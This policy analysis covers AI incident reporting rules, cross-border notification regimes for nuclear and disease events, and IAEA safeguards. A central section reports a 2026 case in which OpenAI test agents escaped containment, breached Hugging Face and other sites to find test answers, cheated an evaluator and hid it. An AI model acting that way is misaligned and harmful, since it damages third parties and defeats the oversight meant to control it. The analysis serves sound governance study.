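The AI Office has strong powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the European Union's amending law, its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. But they need to know that there is something to inspect. In November 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where the EU was affected, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The request suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give it complete information.

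Sharing lessons between AI companies is mostly voluntary. Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement but finds the details of its use unclear. Some American state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even though the federal government may be better placed than a state agency to act on a national security risk.

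### Why national totals do not add up

Suppose the agent in the power cut runs on a model from a frontier developer that all these laws cover. The outage ruins $200 million worth of factory equipment and refrigerated medicines, but nobody is hurt and the agent does not deceive anyone.

If the city is in the EU, the developer has to report once it learns that its model was involved. The damage is serious harm to property, so the Code allows 15 days. The limit would be two days if the disruption to the grid were "serious and irreversible", but the developer could argue that it was reversible because the power came back.

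If the city is in California or New York, the developer does not have to report the outage, because the damage is a fifth of the $1 billion threshold and there are no injuries or deception. China's 2023 rules on generative AI would not cover the outage either, because it involves no illegal content.

From December 2027, the seller of the agent might have to report in the EU as well, depending on whether the agent counts as a "safety component" of the electricity supply. The 2026 amendment narrowed that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and it excludes those that only optimise performance. The seller would probably argue that the agent only optimises performance because it is a tool for running the grid more efficiently. But Orrick notes that a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people, and a regulator could argue that this is true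 of most systems that can cut off a city's power.

If the agent does qualify and the outage spreads across three EU countries, the seller must file with three authorities. With the developer's report to the AI Office, the EU would receive four reports of one event, while California would record none. If the EU received 30 reports in a year and California two, Europe would not necessarily be more dangerous, and the 32 reports could cover a handful of events or many more. The duplicates would be hard to remove, because California will publish only anonymous, aggregated figures.

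A shared format would help with part of this. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that authorities in different countries record the same things in the same way. It is not binding, and countries may adapt it to their own laws. None of the jurisdictions in the table has made it the legal basis for reports. The EU has come closest. In draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) wrote that its incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The Commission has a separate template for general-purpose models that follows the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

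If every country adopted the OECD's criteria, an analyst could match the four European reports and count them as one event. The Californian outage would still be missing, because nobody would be required to report it just because a common form existed. International statistics would also need a common reporting threshold, even if each country kept stricter rules.

### Harms with no single event

All these laws are written for events that happen at a particular time. Some harms instead build up across many small events, or never have a clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues used ten cases to test an eight-step method for deciding which incidents deserve international attention, and harms like these were among the hardest to classify.

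In one case, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. An assessor looking at one image might rate the harm as moderate. Under the test method, assessors therefore group incidents that share a cause and judge them together, as EU law already requires banks to do with related computer failures. SB 53 does not require this. The paper reports that the grouped images passed its severity test even though they did not reach the required level in any single category of harm, so the assessors seem to have used their own judgment to pass them.

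Psychological harm from chatbots is even harder to report. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of serious conditions such as psychosis or mania. Harm of this kind has no single event from which a reporting deadline could run, and a rule that required a report whenever the harm existed would require reports constantly.

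The paper proposes tolerance-based monitoring, an approach taken from finance. Banks expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. For AI, regulators and companies would first agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different developers were comparable. Developers would then track the rate of each harm continuously rather than in occasional studies. Finally, someone would set a normal range and require a report whenever the rate jumped or stayed high. If the tolerance for signs of psychosis or mania were 0.1 per cent, for example, OpenAI would have to report when the number of affected users rose from about 500,000 to about 700,000, even if no individual conversation stood out.

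This would catch changes that the current laws miss, but basing the normal range on today's figures means treating today's harm as acceptable. A rate can also stay flat while the number of people affected doubles along with the user base. The measurements would come from the developers, and a company could lower its reported rate by changing how it detects distress, so outsiders would need to check the method as well as the result. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that reliable baselines would take sustained data collection, probably across several companies.

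### Fear of liability and safe harbours

Even a clear duty to report does not guarantee honest reports. Wei and Heim found that people and companies in other industries commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as reasons for not reporting. Some companies also keep fewer records so that a court has less to find. An AI developer facing lawsuits has the same incentive to leave an unfavorable test result out of its files.

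The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This protection is modest, because a regulator or a victim's lawyer may still learn from the report where to look for evidence.

A safe harbour, which shields those who report promptly and honestly from some penalties or keeps the report itself out of court, is stronger. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain their reports. The survey measured only stated intentions, but aviation has a working example. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to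 punish people.

American railways copied this scheme, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do much better. AI developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting schemes. Anonymity would also be difficult, because there are so few leading companies that anyone who follows the field could probably guess which one had filed a detailed report about a frontier model.

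Removing the consequences of reporting also has drawbacks. Wei and Heim cite evidence that identity theft complaints fell by about 10 per cent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because fear of exposure made the companies more careful. If AI developers could escape penalties by reporting incidents, they would feel less of that pressure, and people harmed by a model might find it harder to prove their case.

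These objections are weakest for near misses, because no victim needs compensation and the report mainly serves to help others learn. GovAI recommends both mandatory reporting of near misses and pilots for safe harbours, and the two proposals fit together well. A pilot could protect the report but not the underlying logs, which a court could still demand if harm came to light later. It could also deny protection to a company that reported only after a journalist or regulator had found out.

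## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. California and the EU already had reporting laws for advanced AI, but the public learned of the breach from the two companies. Over the next two months, it learned of related incidents from OpenAI, a UN agency and Australia's prime minister. GovAI noted that news of several incidents that year had likewise come from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, and it took this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting laws.

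### Who knew what between May and August

In its first account, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been taking a test of hacking skill, with some of the usual safeguards switched off so the company could measure their full ability. They got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

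Weeks before, in late May, OpenAI had noticed models escaping but let the evaluation run, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. According to CyberScoop, which gives the later dates, a monitoring tool flagged the activity on 27 June, and the run continued. It was only after a service failed on 4 July that OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and told the software company JFrog about a flaw in its product. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July.

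Two days later the agents began their attack on Hugging Face, which lasted until 13 July according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, told law enforcement, and published a notice on 16 July. By then it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It said its security team had also discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face was already containing the damage when the two companies made contact.

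The Record pointed out that the companies' first accounts described different routes into Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI did not say what data the agents had reached. Within days, other AI executives were asking OpenAI for more information, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

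OpenAI published a technical report alongside *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. METR published an independent investigation the same day. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

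In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explained that staff had first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. How an incident is categorized can determine how soon a company must report it. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, gives companies less time to report a serious cybersecurity breach than some other incidents.

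### What the authorities heard

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. Nothing suggests that it injured anyone or did $1 billion of damage, so the only reporting category that might have applied is a model deceiving its own developer. The UN's Scientific Panel later concluded that agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, but the law also requires the deception to have materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials could hardly have judged that within the law's 15-day limit, because METR's findings did not appear until late August.

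OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the Act made this incident reportable but might not do the same for future ones. Constantin also questioned whether Europe's rules cover the internal model that OpenAI mainly blamed. The Act may apply more clearly to this incident than to an attack by the internal model alone, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had made available outside the company, was also involved. The notice did not oblige anyone outside OpenAI to investigate, and in July the AI Office could not yet have fined the company for failing to report.

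By contrast, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a second incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. Even so, an informal conversation is a poor substitute for a report, because a report has to set out what the company did to correct the problem.

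What OpenAI told the US federal government is less clear. The National (2026) asked the FBI in July whether the company had informed federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment.

The OECD's press-based monitor recorded the breach in an entry dated 21 July. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) states that no customer data was stolen. The Record had reported that Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach affected customer data, so a reader who relied on the monitor alone would have thought the question was settled.

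### Victims who heard much later

After July, OpenAI began working backward through its records, month by month, to find other sites that its agents had affected. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It started with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a site. On 25 September it added that agents had also sent out some of its training and evaluation data. It had found 53 instances where agents posted user-provided images to hosting sites as unlisted links.

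OpenAI told UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), one of the affected organisations, that a model had targeted the agency's public statistics site more than 16,000 times between April and June (Arete News, *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N*, 2026). UNCTAD said it had lost no confidential information and the site had kept working. The attempts averaged about 175 a day, which the operator of a public website could easily take for ordinary automated traffic. UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting.

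The Australian prime minister announced another case on 23 September, the day the Security Council met to discuss frontier AI. One of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

| Event | When it happened | Who told the public, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
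| Models escape the test environment | Late May | OpenAI, 26 August | About three months |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 3 and 8 days after it ended |
| Attempts on UNCTAD's site | April–June | UNCTAD, late September | At least 12 weeks after the last attempt |
| Access to the Australian database | Not established | The prime minister, 23 September | Not established |

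The delay was short in the only case in the table where the victim is known to have detected the agents itself and publicly disclosed the incident.

### The UN Panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its thematic brief on 21 September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or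 when one might happen.

The Panel said the immediate cause of the breach was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more worried by its second explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of only six days at OpenAI, according to their statement quoted in Pacifici (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their post noted. If OpenAI had published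 nothing and kept METR out, the Panel would have had to work mostly from Hugging Face's account, which covered only the victim's side.

In its summary, the Panel dated the agents' activity to between May and July, but the attempts on UNCTAD's site began in April. UNCTAD disclosed them a few days after the brief came out. This supports the Panel's point that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. The Panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such problems but made no recommendations.

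Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment and sidelined corporate liability. The criticism is a bit unfair, since the Panel did name the security lapses. But OpenAI let the evaluation continue after it saw models escape in May. That was a management decision, and alignment research would not settle who should answer for it.

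### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

There is a reasonable case that OpenAI's reporting was adequate. The company took responsibility eight days after the attack ended, before it had finished investigating, and said it was sharing preliminary findings early to help defenders understand what had happened. Even if it had known about the attack on the first day, a 15-day Californian deadline would not have expired until 24 July, three days after its announcement. Its technical report, which included warnings the company had missed, gave far more detail than the state requires. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary, adds that dated public corrections are not evidence that public reporting failed. That seems right, since investigators of any complicated accident revise their first account.

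But OpenAI did not freely choose when to disclose. Hugging Face had already gone public and law enforcement had a complaint, so someone might have traced the agents anyway. A better test of voluntary disclosure is how a company handles events that nobody else has noticed, and OpenAI did worse on this test. UNCTAD waited months for a full picture, though OpenAI may not have looked yet rather than kept quiet. Collins (2026) made the more serious charge of concealment in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. A reporting law cannot make a company disclose incidents it has not found, but it can require the company to look for them and set a deadline for reporting any it finds.

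### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published Zaheed Kara's brief on 18 September. Each of its seven recommendations corresponds to something that went wrong or that depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

| Recommendation | Gap in this case |
|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses mandatory | No law clearly required OpenAI to report the escapes it saw in late May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were in an internal test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model |
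| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR's team needed OpenAI's agreement and had six days on site |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face went public without knowing whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI can only search earlier months in the records it kept |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident |
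| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share lessons across the industry | OpenAI resumed evaluations two days before the attack, and no rule required an outside check first |

The near-miss rule might have prevented the breach, but only if a report had been due early enough. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the escapes of late May, a report would have reached the state by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. A report on the alert of 27 June would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems or trying to get in. New York's 72-hour deadline, which does not apply until 2027, would have required that report by 30 June. Someone would also have had to read the report and press OpenAI to stop the run, which OpenAI's own staff had let continue despite having the same information.

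An outside check on repairs looks more promising, because it would have come between the shutdown of 4 July and the restart. There is less evidence that a safe harbour would have helped. Fear of liability may have kept OpenAI from filing a formal report on RubyGems, but the Act's unclear threshold may also have been the reason.

All seven proposals concern developers' obligations to regulators and to each other. If an official in California learned that an AI agent had entered an Australian government database, none of the proposals would require that official to tell the Australian government.

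## How governments notify one another of dangerous events

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) dates the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's health statistics service to June 2026, roughly three months before the Australian public learned of it. No international rule required the United States to warn Australia, even if any American official knew earlier. Governments do have such rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

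A notification is a message from one government to another, or to an international body, about an event that may cross borders. An official who receives a domestic report needs to know whether this kind of event must be reported abroad (the trigger), whom to contact at any hour (the contact point) and how long the government has to send the notification (the deadline). The recipient needs to know how serious the event is, which is easier if both countries use the same severity scale. Both governments also need rules on what the recipient may do with the message, because a country has good reason to keep quiet if it expects its warning to lead to a trade ban or to an attack on the weakness it has disclosed.

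### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not tell other countries when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes found that the leak was not theirs, worked out from the wind where it had come from, and asked the Soviet government, which at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

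Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that may be affected. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the weather, radiation levels and protective measures. Each party names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

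The Convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the country that had the accident judges for itself whether the release could matter abroad. The IAEA passes on notifications and can offer help, but the Convention gives it no power to investigate a suspected accident or penalise a country for failing to report one. Its inspectors work under separate agreements and look for the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five officially recognised nuclear powers have said they would report those too.

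Officials rate the severity of events using a separate system, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and an OECD agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 (anomaly) to 7 (major accident), and each level is about ten times more severe than the one below. Officials consider the effects on people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside the plant, and the failure of safety layers. Because failed safety layers count, a near miss can be rated up to 3 even if no radiation escapes. The IAEA asks countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours, but participation is voluntary.

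Each country rates its own nuclear accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 at level 4, raised it to 5 a week later, and raised it to 7 only on 12 April. This did not delay Japan's warning to the IAEA, which it sent on the first day, because the duty to notify does not depend on the rating. An AI scheme that required a severity score before a government could send a warning would lose this advantage.

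Japan could hardly have hidden the Fukushima accident, which was broadcast live on television, but a state could stay silent when the source of a release was less obvious. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. Most analyses pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia denied that an accident had happened there and sent no notification. It could also have argued that the Convention did not apply, because the levels in Europe were too low to endanger health.

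Instruments in neighbouring countries have probably done more to make states report than any clause in the Convention. They make it hard for a state to deny that something happened, even when they do not identify who is responsible. Most AI incidents leave no such trace abroad. Even Hugging Face, which detected the agents inside its own systems, could not tell whose they were.

### Disease outbreaks

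Until 2005, the international rules on disease covered only a few diseases, by then just cholera, plague and yellow fever. When the respiratory disease SARS emerged in southern China in November 2002, China therefore had no treaty duty to report it. China informed the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation.

WHO's members responded with a new version of the International Health Regulations, which has bound nearly every country since 2007. It relies mainly on four questions that officials can ask about any event, including one whose cause they don't know:

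1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO of an event if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions in the International Health Regulations. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO, through an office that WHO can reach at any time. These 72 hours start only when the report reaches the national authorities, so a local official who is afraid to report an event can delay notification by days or weeks.

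WHO may use unofficial sources, such as news stories and messages from doctors, without waiting for a government to report an event. It may then ask the government to confirm the information, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. In September 2019, WHO heard unofficially of a suspected Ebola death in Tanzania's largest city. Tanzania said it had no Ebola but withheld the details of its tests, and WHO made the refusal public.

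WHO also learned of COVID-19 from an unofficial source. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received some on 3 January. The more harmful delays came afterwards. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but nobody published the genome until 11 January, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

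WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the record at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria eight days earlier. It also found that many countries spent February waiting to see what would happen. Earlier notification would have helped, but it would not have made governments act on it.

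South Africa reported the Omicron variant much more quickly, on 24 November 2021. Within days, dozens of countries had barred travellers from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. The Regulations require a country to justify restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice, but set no penalty for failing to do so. Governments seem to report most readily when they want help or expect the news to get out anyway. Under the fourth question, the prospect of travel and trade bans counts as a reason to notify, but it also strongly discourages governments from doing so.

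In June 2024, WHO's members agreed amendments to the Regulations, which took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the Regulations, and set up a committee to support compliance. They did not add a penalty for failing to report or let WHO enter a country without its consent. Amendments bind every party that does not object in time. Almost every state had accepted the existing duty to report, but some rejected even these modest additions, including the United States, Israel and Italy. The US government, which was already leaving WHO, argued that the amendments would give the organisation undue influence over American health policy.

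### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how this would work. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a channel later that week, when Xi visited Washington.

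ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the published commitment, which is one sentence long. In the White House's version, the two countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version of that sentence differs only in using "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

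Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that the kinds of notification each side would give were also unclear. On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to "serious incidents", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported that each government would swiftly tell the other about incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

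| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and affect safety | Two yeses to four questions, or one of four diseases | "Serious incidents", undefined |
| Contact point | National contact points and the IAEA, at all hours | National offices and WHO, at all hours | Not announced |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | "Swiftly", with no figure |
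| Severity scale | INES, separate from the trigger | None for notifications; WHO declares emergencies | Not announced |
| Use of the message | Free, unless given in confidence | WHO usually keeps it from other countries until set conditions are met | Not announced |

The gaps matter because an AI accident can look like an attack. Suppose that an American company's agent escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably assume that the US government was behind it. A call within hours could prevent retaliation, but the company would first have to tell American officials about the escape, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told the federal government about the Hugging Face breach. Lim and Kok noted that the plan did not involve the private sector, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom they interviewed,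 doubted whether the two sides would use the channel effectively.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. As Lim and Kok recalled, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing was more hopeful about the AI channel, because he thought it required the two sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to have strategic trust. But he wanted designated contacts, a common way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, and the two governments have announced none of these. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis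 communications between their armed forces. It is therefore not obvious which channel they would use for an incident with a military AI system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported no progress on the incident channel, and neither government appears to have since published a trigger, an operator or a response time for the channel. The two leaders are due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

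Even a well-designed channel between the United States and China would not have carried a warning to Australia. The United States would probably resist extending it to other countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

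### When an AI incident should go abroad

The channel could use a trigger from an eight-step method developed by a taskforce at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Gomez and colleagues tested the method on ten cases, and *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, sets out its criteria in order. The table applies these criteria to the hypothetical power cut in country B.

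| Criterion | The power cut |
|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Unknown until investigators see the logs; then yes |
| 2. Is the event in scope? (Military use, for example, is not.) | Yes |
| 3. Does it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once. | Probably not, if the operator could still switch the agent off |
| 4. Is it part of a pattern that assessors should judge as a whole? | Not unless other networks report similar failures |
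| 5. Is the harm severe enough, on a five-level scale? | Debatable: $200 million in damage, but no injuries |
| 6. Does containing it require cooperation across borders? | Yes, because forty other countries use the agent |
| 7. Is there irreversible harm with consequences beyond the affected country? | Probably not |
| 8. If it was a near miss, does it reveal a risk that others have not dealt with? | This would apply if staff had stopped the agent in time |

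The case meets the sixth criterion, which is enough for it to be reported abroad. The four health questions, with minor changes to their wording, lead to the same result. They require at least two yes answers, and this case gets four because the outage was serious, it was unexpected, the same fault could appear in forty other countries, and some of those countries might ban the agent.

The two methods differ more on the first day, when officials in B know only that a city has lost power for no visible reason. That is already serious and unexpected, so under the health questions they would have to notify within 72 hours. Under Arcadia's criteria, they could not get past the first step until the network operator or the seller handed over the logs. If governments applied the health questions unchanged to AI, however, every unexplained power cut or hack could become an AI notification. A sensible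 compromise would be to let a government send a provisional warning as soon as it had reason to suspect that AI was involved, and withdraw it if the logs showed otherwise.

Arcadia's third criterion works better than the health questions for dangers that have not yet done visible harm. If a model has helped someone with a biological weapon but nobody has fallen ill, officials might judge that the effect is not serious and be unsure whether it could spread. Arcadia's method escalates the case immediately, much as the Regulations do for smallpox. Excluding military use makes the scheme easier for governments to accept, but it also leaves out some of the incidents that the United States and China would be most likely to mistake for attacks.

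Neither method works unless those who must apply it hear about the event. Gomez and Machado found that some incidents, such as influence campaigns run by states, left no sign in any developer's systems and were detected only by intelligence agencies and journalists. Spotting a pattern across several companies would also require them to share data in a common format. WHO can address part of this problem because it has the power to take a rumour to a government and demand a reply within a day. No organisation can do this for AI. The OECD's press monitor could supply the rumours, but governments do not have to answer the OECD's questions about them. Even WHO needs a government's permission to visit the site of an outbreak, whereas many states have agreed in advance to IAEA inspections of their nuclear plants.

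## How nuclear safeguards detect a violation

States accept nuclear inspections in advance as part of the IAEA's safeguards, a system of declarations, accounts and checks meant to reveal whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The main legal basis for safeguards is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, covering all its nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors.

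### From declaration to finding

A comprehensive agreement works in five steps:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each facility that will hold any.
2. Plant operators record every gain and loss of material, and a national authority reports the totals to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare the records with what is in the plant. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and leave cameras and seals behind to cover the time between visits.
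4. Once a year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state.
5. If the inspectors have found a problem, the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit, decides whether the state has broken its agreement. The Board can refer the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

Inspectors can report technical findings, such as a broken seal or missing plutonium, but in the fifth step diplomats vote on behalf of their governments on whether these findings amount to non-compliance.

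The system is fairly cheap. The IAEA's regular safeguards budget has recently been somewhat over €150 million a year, or less than €1 million per state, and some governments add voluntary contributions. In 2025, inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). They also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. In 2024, inspections covered more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA.

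### How much material matters, and how soon

Because inspectors cannot pursue every missing gram, the IAEA defines a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. It also sets timeliness goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that this much material is missing. The goals are shorter for material a state could turn into a weapon sooner.

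The significant quantity for uranium depends on how enriched it is. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, and uranium with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
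| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some physicists have argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less than 8 kg of plutonium. Lower limits would require more inspections and more precise measurements.

### The accounting equation

Nuclear accountants check a plant's books as an auditor might check a warehouse:

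material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg and has 127 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 120 + 400 − 390 − 127 = 3 kg. Someone might have stolen it, but plutonium also sticks to the inside of pipes, and every measurement has some error. If the combined error is typically about 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg is not unusual.

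Measurement uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003, Japan announced that its Tokai plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over about 25 years than it should have, then cut the figure to 59 kg after recalculating. There was no sign of diversion, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. At such plants, inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and instruments that measure continuously.

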